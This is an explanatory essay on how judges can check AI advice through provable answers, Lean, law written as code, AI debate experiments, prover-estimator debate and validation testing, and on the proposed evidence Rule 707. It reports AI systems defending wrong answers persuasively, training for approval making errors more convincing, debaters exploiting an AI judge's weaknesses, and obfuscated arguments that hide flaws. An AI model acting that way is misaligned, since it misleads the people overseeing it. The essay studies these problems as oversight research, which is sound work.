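Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. The pair scored 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people. They point out that their single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low score.

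### Models that prove their answers

A verifier that learns from examples may have weaknesses nobody has found. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to satisfy a verifier that people had written and proved sound. They tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both.

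For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The proof is a pair of numbers, 4 and −5, for which

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger. No proof of this kind exists for a wrong answer, so *s* is exactly zero.

| Training | Answers correct | Answers correct and proved |
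|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The accuracy figures are averages, so a user with one pair of numbers cannot tell from them whether the answer for that pair is correct. An accepted proof shows that it is, but a missing proof is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. About 97% of the unproved answers from the model in the second row were correct, so anyone who rejected them all would lose a lot of good advice. Completeness depends on how well the model has learned to write proofs, while soundness depends only on the verifier.

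### Proofs checked in Lean

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and checking proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof and either accepts the proof or rejects it with an error (*Decodable but Not Faithful*, 2026). Lean therefore makes much of mathematics checkable, as Amit and colleagues' verifier did for common divisors.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The Lean proof checker accepted the proof, so nobody has to question the model that wrote it or know how the model found it.

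A person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that a borrower never paid more than he owed, and writes this as "debt minus payments is at least zero". If the amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. The statement is then true of every borrower, including those who overpaid, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. The statement usually takes far less work to read than the proof, but the reader has to know the definitions behind it and check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions.

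Someone also has to work out what a theorem implies outside mathematics. The same month, Anthropic published machine-checked results, including a new attack, on the lattice cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Checking the results in Lean could not establish whether systems in use were at risk. A panel of cryptographers examined this question in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that the attack does not break the US standards.

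### Law written as code

Some law is already close to a formal statement. The French tax code has about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority uses a program to calculate each taxpayer's tax from it. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how researchers reconstructed the program's custom language from 1990, gave it an exact meaning, and wrote a modern replacement. They hope eventually to prove that the program computes tax as the law requires.

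*Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language designed for statutes, which often give a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later. Catala follows the same structure, with exceptions that override the rule. Its creators used it for complex sections of the US tax code and for French family benefits. They also proved that their method of translating Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning.

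Suppose families with two or more children get €100 a month, except that those earning over €60,000 get €50. A program can show that a family with two children and an income of €62,000 gets €50, and list the rule and the exception it applied. An official can check this in seconds, though she still has to confirm the income. A lawyer also has to confirm that the code matches the statute, just as a mathematician has to read the formal statement of a theorem. But the lawyer can do this once for all families, while an official who relies on a chatbot's reading of the statute has to check that reading in every case.

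Even this rule contains a word that may need interpretation. If a child spends alternate weeks with each parent, the program cannot decide which household the child belongs to unless the law or an official has already settled that. Terms such as "reasonable" leave far more open to interpretation. A programmer could replace "reasonable notice" with "14 days' notice", which would make the rule easy to check but would change the law. Or the programmer could let the judge decide whether the notice was reasonable and have the program work out only what follows from her answer.

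That second approach can still spare the judge some work. The program can calculate what the borrower owes if the bank's notice was reasonable and what he owes if it wasn't. If the amounts are the same, the judge doesn't have to decide whether the notice was reasonable. If they differ, she has to decide it on arguments that no verifier of this kind can check.

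## A second AI that argues the other side

Lawyers argue about whether a bank gave reasonable notice, and no program can prove the answer. A judge who asks an AI adviser usually gets one answer and arguments for it. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's advice is in this position. The judge can ask questions, but she doesn't know what the adviser has left out.

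A second AI that has read the same file may know what to question in the first AI's advice. In a debate, the second AI argues against the first, and the decision-maker judges which is right. The second AI in effect cross-examines the first on her behalf, raising challenges she would not have thought of. She then has to rule only on the point still in dispute.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this five-step method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly.

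1. Both AIs receive the question.
2. Each states its answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

In their example, a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement, because it sounds warmer, and Alaska after Alice's objection, but the debate continues until one side has no reply that would change her mind. She never reads a full list of the arguments for each place.

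The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. Without an opponent, the truth may have no advantage. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models persuaded unsure people of truths and falsehoods equally well. Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

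The rules differ from a courtroom's in two ways. Each AI chooses which answer to defend, so neither has to lie. And an AI loses if its opponent exposes a single flaw, even if it also made several good points.

If the training works, the AI learns to give answers that would hold up in a debate, so nobody needs to run one afterwards. A judge using a commercial chatbot can't assume it has learned this, so she would have to run the debate herself.

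### From 64 pages to one

Irving and colleagues show how two AIs could debate the number of primes below some enormous limit. The same method works for a contract. Suppose an AI adviser puts the total fees in a 64-page loan agreement at R41,200, a rival AI objects that this is too high, and the judge has time to read only one page. The adviser must give a separate total for each half of the contract, and the rival must choose the half it disputes. They keep dividing the disputed part in this way until they disagree about a single page, which the judge can read.

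| Round | First adviser's totals | Pages the rival disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pages 1–32: R17,400; pages 33–64: R23,800 | 33–64 |
| 2 | Pages 33–48: R14,300; pages 49–64: R9,500 | 33–48 |
| 3 | Pages 33–40: R5,100; pages 41–48: R9,200 | 41–48 |
| 4 | Pages 41–44: R3,600; pages 45–48: R5,600 | 45–48 |
| 5 | Pages 45–46: R4,400; pages 47–48: R1,200 | 45–46 |
| 6 | Page 45: R3,000; page 46: R1,400 | 45 |

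The judge checks that each pair of totals adds up to the figure in dispute, then reads page 45. The fee there is R500, so the first adviser loses. If its original total had been right, it could have given correct totals in every round, and the last page would have matched its figure.

Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 pages and twenty for about a million. Random checks are much less efficient, since a page picked at random from 64 has only a 1 in 64 chance of containing the single error. With perfect players, debate covers every problem in PSPACE without the judge asking random questions, while a single prover can cover that class only if the verifier's questions are unpredictable.

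A rival can also expose omissions. In the invented debt case, a rival that had found the reversed payment on page 31 could have quoted it. If the rival finds nothing, that is evidence that there is nothing to find, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the rival searched.

### Judges who had not read the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first tested the idea with 19 people, most of them from a university debating team. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story she had not read. Two debaters who could see the story each defended one answer, and could show her short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In the consultancy version, she heard from one person, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

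Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were shorter. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence without being asked. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked good evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

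When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% compared with 80%). GPT-4 quoted too little of the story and was bad at defending wrong answers.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used a newer version of GPT-4 and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting the judges ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy, so the benefit seems to have come from the opponent's challenges.

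Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, with another AI as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The second result fits the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a single model for approval made its wrong answers more convincing. If the first result holds generally, the same kind of training could make the judge more accurate when a rival AI argues the other side.

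The genuine quotations were essential. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

A real judge, unlike these participants, can open the file, though she may not have time to read it all. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues that come closer to her situation. The judges had 90 seconds with the text and then read a debate of one or two turns. Reading the debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. The debates may have been too short, since a debater who expects no further challenge can exaggerate safely.

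Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*) used AI judges to compare debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set. When the questions were about a text that only the debaters could read, debate also made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering alone, though judges that could read the text themselves did better still. When the judge had all the information and was just less capable than the debaters, debate improved its accuracy little or not at all.

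### Judges who did not know the subject

Two later studies tested people who lacked knowledge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The AI debaters could cite scientific sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over a consultancy. People with mainstream views benefited most, mainly because they kept their correct answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

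*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that few people know well. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return to normal.

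| Study | What the judge lacked | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of COVID-19 research | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of science and technology | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in all four studies. But judges in debates were far more accurate when they lacked a text that the debaters could quote than when they lacked knowledge of the subject. Debaters can easily show a judge a missing passage, but background knowledge takes longer to supply, and a debater's 100 words may not be enough.

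Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in both kinds of study. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among the most confident judgments. A judge who is still unsure after a debate therefore has good reason to investigate further. Carro and colleagues also combined judges' votes, giving more weight to confident judges, and reached 65.3% accuracy. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy.

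Rhetoric can still sway the result. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Neither side was allowed to invent facts. Giving one side a rhetorical trick, such as legal-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy or more words, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. On the other hand, nobody had trained these models to win. In a study by Wells and colleagues that Carro and colleagues cite, training through debate improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses.

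People in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier experiments, where quotations from the text made debate effective.

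### When one good adviser is better

The consultants in these experiments defended the wrong answer about half the time. A good AI adviser is wrong much less often, which makes the comparison unfair to consultancy. Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. For an adviser that is right with probability *a*, this gives:

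accuracy with one adviser = 0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

The result exceeds the 70% that judges reached after debate when *a* is above about 70%. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, judges would reach about 79%, or 90% if they simply followed its advice. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better adviser's arguments the same way and that its remaining mistakes would be no harder to spot. Even so, it suggests that an evenly matched debate can waste good advice.

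A fairer version lets the adviser choose its own answer and assigns an opponent to argue against it. Kenton and colleagues tried this with AI judges. An adviser arguing alone convinced the judges about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, the judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Like any other check, adding an opponent becomes less worthwhile as the adviser gets more accurate.

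A large gap in ability between the judge and the AI is a separate problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise a stronger AI, based on four games. Debate was the most likely to succeed for a given gap, but every method worked less well as the supervised AI grew stronger.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Dividing the contract in half worked because the rival could identify which half was wrong. Sometimes, though, an AI can tell that a conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 after experiments in which people debated tricky physics questions. Dishonest debaters could make long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, but neither side could say which step was wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

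Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from arithmetic. A very long number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime but doesn't find the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest adviser says the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the rival can only guess which. It will probably dispute a range that contains no factor, and lose.

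Something similar could happen if an adviser valued a company at R90 million using 300 small assumptions. The only recent offer was R40 million, which gives the rival reason to doubt the valuation, but every assumption looks defensible on its own. A judge who rules only on a single disputed assumption will probably accept the valuation. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their debates, perhaps because short quotations could settle most questions about the stories.

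Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by no longer requiring the rival to find the mistake. The first AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. The second, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to pick a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

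In simplified form, the prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it names the right direction and loses that amount if it names the wrong one. Suppose one part in ten is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when the part is false. On average it gets:

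0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover therefore gains nothing in this step from an argument with a hidden flaw. An honest prover that has correctly identified all ten parts as true would gain 0.1 every time.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The honest prover must know the right answer to every part it might have to defend, and the person must judge the last point correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by an amount that grows very quickly with the number of parts in each step, so there can only be a few. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, then

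chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρε

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a *ρ* of 4 for this argument. If each study has a 1% chance of being flawed, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For a chain of 20 steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 20 and the limit is 20%.

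By design, the method will reject some correct arguments because they are too delicate. A judge would turn down some good advice in exchange for protection against arguments with hidden flaws. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the error. The theorem concerns AIs trained on these rewards, so it gives no direct evidence about how well a human judge would handle a list of probabilities from two chatbots.

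### What rivals need to know and want

Economists studied rival advisers long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts added rivals to the earlier disclosure model, in which a party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A judge who hears from rivals can decide correctly without being suspicious of silence, as she must be with a single adviser. This works if, for every wrong decision she might make, some party prefers the right one and has the evidence to bring it about.

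Suppose a borrower owes a bank R70,000. If the judge is about to order him to pay R98,000, he will produce receipts for the missing R28,000. If she is about to order R50,000, the bank will produce the unpaid bills. R70,000 is the only amount at which neither side has anything useful to add.

The result fails when nobody who has the evidence wants to show it. In the Los Angeles default cases, the debtor isn't there. In other cases, both parties may prefer to hide a document, perhaps because it would help a guarantor who is not in court. An AI debate gives the AIs opposing interests by letting only one side win, and certified quotations prevent them from faking documents. But neither rule ensures that at least one AI has found the decisive page.

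That is a particular concern when both advisers are copies of one model, as in the experiments by Rahman and by Carro. Copies are equally skilled, which avoids a common complaint about real trials, noted by Michael and colleagues, that one side has the better lawyer. But copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a rival catches 80% of the first adviser's errors when its own mistakes are unrelated. If half of the first adviser's errors come from something both models get wrong, such as a misread date, and the rival catches none of these, its overall rate falls to 40%. The two advisers will also agree on the wrong date, so the judge will have no reason to check it.

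Carro and colleagues found some indirect evidence for mixing models, though it concerns AI judges. When panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models, discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. Models from different companies may still share errors. A human opponent also has information that neither model has. Masina knew which payments he had made, while a second chatbot would have had only the file.

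### Asking for the best case on each side

A judge can already try a modest version of this. In one conversation she asks a model for the strongest case that the bank's notice was reasonable, and in another for the strongest case that it was not. She limits each case to three points and asks for a page reference for every factual claim. Then she pastes each case into the other conversation and asks for the case's weakest point. If the two sides disagree about whether a letter went out on 3 March or 13 March, she can check the letter herself.

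This is much weaker than the debates in the experiments. Nothing rewards the model for winning, and it may argue one side better than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive, at least to an AI judge, when they argued for what they already believed. One case may therefore seem stronger because the model already agreed with it. Two polished cases can also make a settled question look open. The judge should therefore also ask for the model's own view, in a separate conversation that doesn't suggest an answer.

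When both parties have lawyers, the judge already hears both sides, usually from people who have spent more time on the file than she has. A second AI would probably add more in the default cases, where nobody argues for the debtor. The court could assign it to look for reasons to refuse the claim, preferably using a different model from the first AI and its own search of the file.

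## Testing the adviser before relying on it

Opponents, proofs and quotations are ways to check one piece of advice at a time. By the time a breath-alcohol reading reaches court, the driver has sobered up and nobody can check the reading, so the state checks the machine instead. In California, as Roth describes, technicians must regularly test the machine on a sample of known alcohol concentration and get a result within 0.01 percentage points of the true value. The operator must also watch the driver for at least 15 minutes before the test, because a belch can leave alcohol in the mouth and distort the reading.

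A court could test an AI adviser in much the same way, on cases whose answers the court already knows, and then follow its advice in similar cases without rechecking each one. Such tests would supply the accuracy estimates that Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard requires. They can't show whether the advice in a particular case is wrong, so they are most useful for large numbers of similar decisions, such as the default judgments in Los Angeles.

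### Substitutes for cross-examination

Roth argues that a machine's claim may be false by design, ambiguous, or the product of faulty analysis, and that the cause may be how people built the machine, what they put into it, or how they used and maintained it. A thermometer in front of an air duct measures correctly but misleads anyone who wants to know the room's temperature. An eight may look like a six on a digital thermometer with a dying battery. A test should therefore cover both the software and the people who use it. A chatbot that reconciles payments perfectly will still mislead the judge if a clerk uploads only half the bank statements.

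Several of Roth's proposals correspond to things a cross-examiner does. For example, a lawyer can ask an expert whether their opinion would change if one fact were different. Roth would similarly give the opposing party access to the machine before trial to try different inputs and assumptions. The makers of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, offered defendants such access for a limited time, but without the source code.

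Reading the code can also reveal faults. An expert who reviewed the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine used in New Jersey, documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The courts still admitted the machine's results, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that any error had produced a false reading. However, New Jersey's supreme court ordered changes to the program. Code review reveals less about a language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. Roth thought trying out a program might be as important as reading its code, and for language models it is probably more important.

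A cross-examiner can also confront a witness with an earlier statement that contradicts the testimony. For machines, Roth suggests that prosecutors might have to disclose every run of a DNA program on the same sample, including runs with different assumptions, so that they can't present only the most helpful result. By the same reasoning, a judge who asked a chatbot the same question three times and got two different answers should disclose all three replies.

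Courts have considered such requests. In a 1975 tax prosecution, the defendant asked for earlier lists of people who, according to the tax authority's computer, had not filed returns. He wanted to see whether the computer had been wrong about any of them. The court refused because he had other ways to test the computer, including his own expert's access to the system.

Most judges rely on validation studies, in which researchers compare a machine's results with known answers. Roth warns that these studies are often done under ideal conditions, whereas laboratories use DNA software for the degraded samples that people can't interpret. Some outputs also have no known answer to compare with, such as a program's figure for how strongly the evidence suggests that a suspect's DNA is in a mixture. In *People v. Hillary*, a New York case, two such programs gave different results, although courts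 in many places had accepted both as reliable.

### A proposed rule for AI evidence

Roth has also worked on a proposed US rule for AI evidence, Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Under the existing Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the court, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert's methods are reliable and reliably applied. But a police officer who runs a facial recognition program is not testifying as an expert, so the officer might report the result without anyone having to show that the program works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), which carries the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, points out that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit.

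The hearsay rule generally keeps out second-hand statements by people, but it probably doesn't cover AI. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the source and that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, therefore borrowed the standards for expert witnesses. In August 2025, it published a draft that applied them to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

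The committee received 59 written comments. By its count, 3 supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts can already handle complicated computer analysis. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected that Rule 702 was worded for human experts and said the committee should define separate standards for machines.

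The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, contrary to the committee's intent. The worry is reasonable, because setting conditions for offering AI output without an expert might encourage parties to leave out the expert, who could at least be questioned in front of the jury.

The Justice Department and Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The department told the committee that the problem had not yet come up in court and that judges could already insist on an expert. Owens replied that defenders were seeing such evidence now. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that looks for patterns in them and infers who is connected to whom. Because the AI tool does an expert's work, she wanted it to meet the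 standards that apply to experts.

In May 2026, the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to show that the AI was reliable before the court could admit the evidence, and another required an expert at the trial as well. Members preferred the third, under which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert, but in exceptional circumstances the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate. The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

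Its definition of AI is still broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which arguably includes software that adds up the points in a risk score.

Under the note that accompanies the redraft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But the party can make up for the missing explanation with an expert who describes how the developers trained the system and with validation studies that show a low error rate. The note also lists as relevant whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

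The committee decided not to proceed for now. It wanted technical experts and practising lawyers to examine the redraft at a symposium, which Lexvisio dates to 15 October 2026. Beforehand, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, proposed in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the symposium discuss whether anyone can properly test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The redraft's note acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the opponent could present contrary data or inconsistent outputs, and that the judge could warn the jury not to assume the evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

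The rule's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. In an abstract that appeared on the day of the symposium, Bellin writes that the original proposal did not survive public comment. The committee had agreed in May that the redraft would need a new round of comments, so the rule could not have become law in 2026 whatever the symposium concluded.

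Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. Roth rejected a similar idea in 2017 because she thought a general rule of exclusion would be hard to draft and would keep out accurate evidence such as Google Earth's. She also thought the hearsay rule itself had little empirical support. Bellin and Roth both think the present rules leave a gap.

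Neither would apply to advice that a judge seeks privately. If a bank in an American court offered ChatGPT's table of payments as evidence, the redraft would require the bank to notify the borrower and, ordinarily, provide an expert. If the judge asked ChatGPT for the same table, as in *Masina*, Rule 707 would require nothing, and she would have only her court's guidance on judges' use of AI. A court choosing an adviser could still use the questions in the committee's note.

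### Changing one fact at a time

The Stanford researchers changed only the defendants' names in their debt cases. The same method can show how much weight an adviser gives to the law. The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used it in *Judge AI*, repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for 31 US federal judges.

The case was an appeal from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his support towards the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that did not require this proof, which favoured upholding his conviction, and the rest received one that did, which favoured reversal. The defendant's attitude also varied, though it had no bearing on the legal question. In some versions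 he regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while in others he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times. Their published comparisons imply the following rates.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o upheld conviction | Judges upheld conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% |
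| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% |

Overall, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98% of the time when precedent favoured upholding it and 76% when precedent favoured reversal. The judges upheld it more often when precedent favoured reversal (86%) than when it favoured upholding (65%), but this may be due to chance, because each version went to only six to ten judges. Sympathy significantly affected the judges but not GPT-4o. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so anyone who read only those reasons would have missed its effect.

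GPT-4o responded to precedent, but it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs in which precedent favoured overturning it. Law students in the same experiment upheld it 60% of the time in that situation. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased towards upholding convictions. A defendant would want to know about such a bias, and a single well-reasoned opinion from the model would not reveal it. However, the precedents were not binding, so upholding the conviction was not necessarily a legal mistake.

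The experiment tested an adviser that worked from summaries, which is slightly different from one that reads the whole file. The trial judgment averaged about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so the model first summarized the judgment and the precedent. The summaries may have left out details that the judges could look up.

An apparent influence on the adviser's decisions can also be due to chance. GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction in 90% of 50 runs and the unsympathetic defendant's in 84%. That six-point gap could easily be luck. A tester would need about 500 runs for each defendant to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Even those 1,000 runs would cover only one case and one model, so they would not show how the adviser treats sympathetic people in other kinds of case, such as a rent dispute.

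The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case and a better model, GPT-5. The model had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident, a task that 61 federal judges had done in an earlier experiment. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska would let her recover all of it, while Kansas capped such damages at $250,000.

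The experimenters told some participants to imagine they sat on a court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others were to imagine a court in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied the location of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

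GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Neither favoured the more sympathetic person. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Only some older models that do not reason before answering did slightly worse than the judges.

Posner and Saran hesitate to call the judges' other answers errors. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, and a judge might reasonably think another state had the stronger connection. Some legal theorists also think judges are right to depart from a rule that would produce an injustice. The defence based on discretion is much weaker for Wyoming, where the judge only had to identify the state where the accident happened. An adviser that always follows the rule would be useful to a judge there, who could then decide whether the case called for departing from it.

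### What a clean record shows

Suppose a court tests an adviser on 300 past cases with known answers and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because an adviser that is wrong once in a thousand cases would usually get through 300 without a mistake. If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − p)^n

If the adviser's error rate *p* is about 1%, the chance that it makes no errors in 300 cases is 5%. At a higher error rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that an adviser with a clean record over 300 cases has an error rate of at most about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

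| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the stakes and on how many decisions follow. In a court that receives 30,000 requests a year, a 1% limit would mean up to 300 wrong recommendations. But with an error rate that low, a human reviewer could easily do harm by rejecting good advice, as the earlier formula for team accuracy showed.

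The 5% also matters when someone chooses which results to report. Suppose 20 companies each sell an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time. On average, one of the 20 advisers will make no errors in its 300 cases, and its seller can advertise a perfect record. A single company can expect the same if it tests 20 versions and publishes only the best result. A court can avoid this by choosing the cases itself and deciding beforehand how many to use.

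### Where the record stops applying

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. If 270 of the 300 were simple reconciliations and 30 involved reversed payments, the lowest limit the record supports for reversed payments is 9.5%. It supports no limit for child custody disputes, which were not tested. Courts are most likely to want help with unusual cases, for which they have the fewest past examples.

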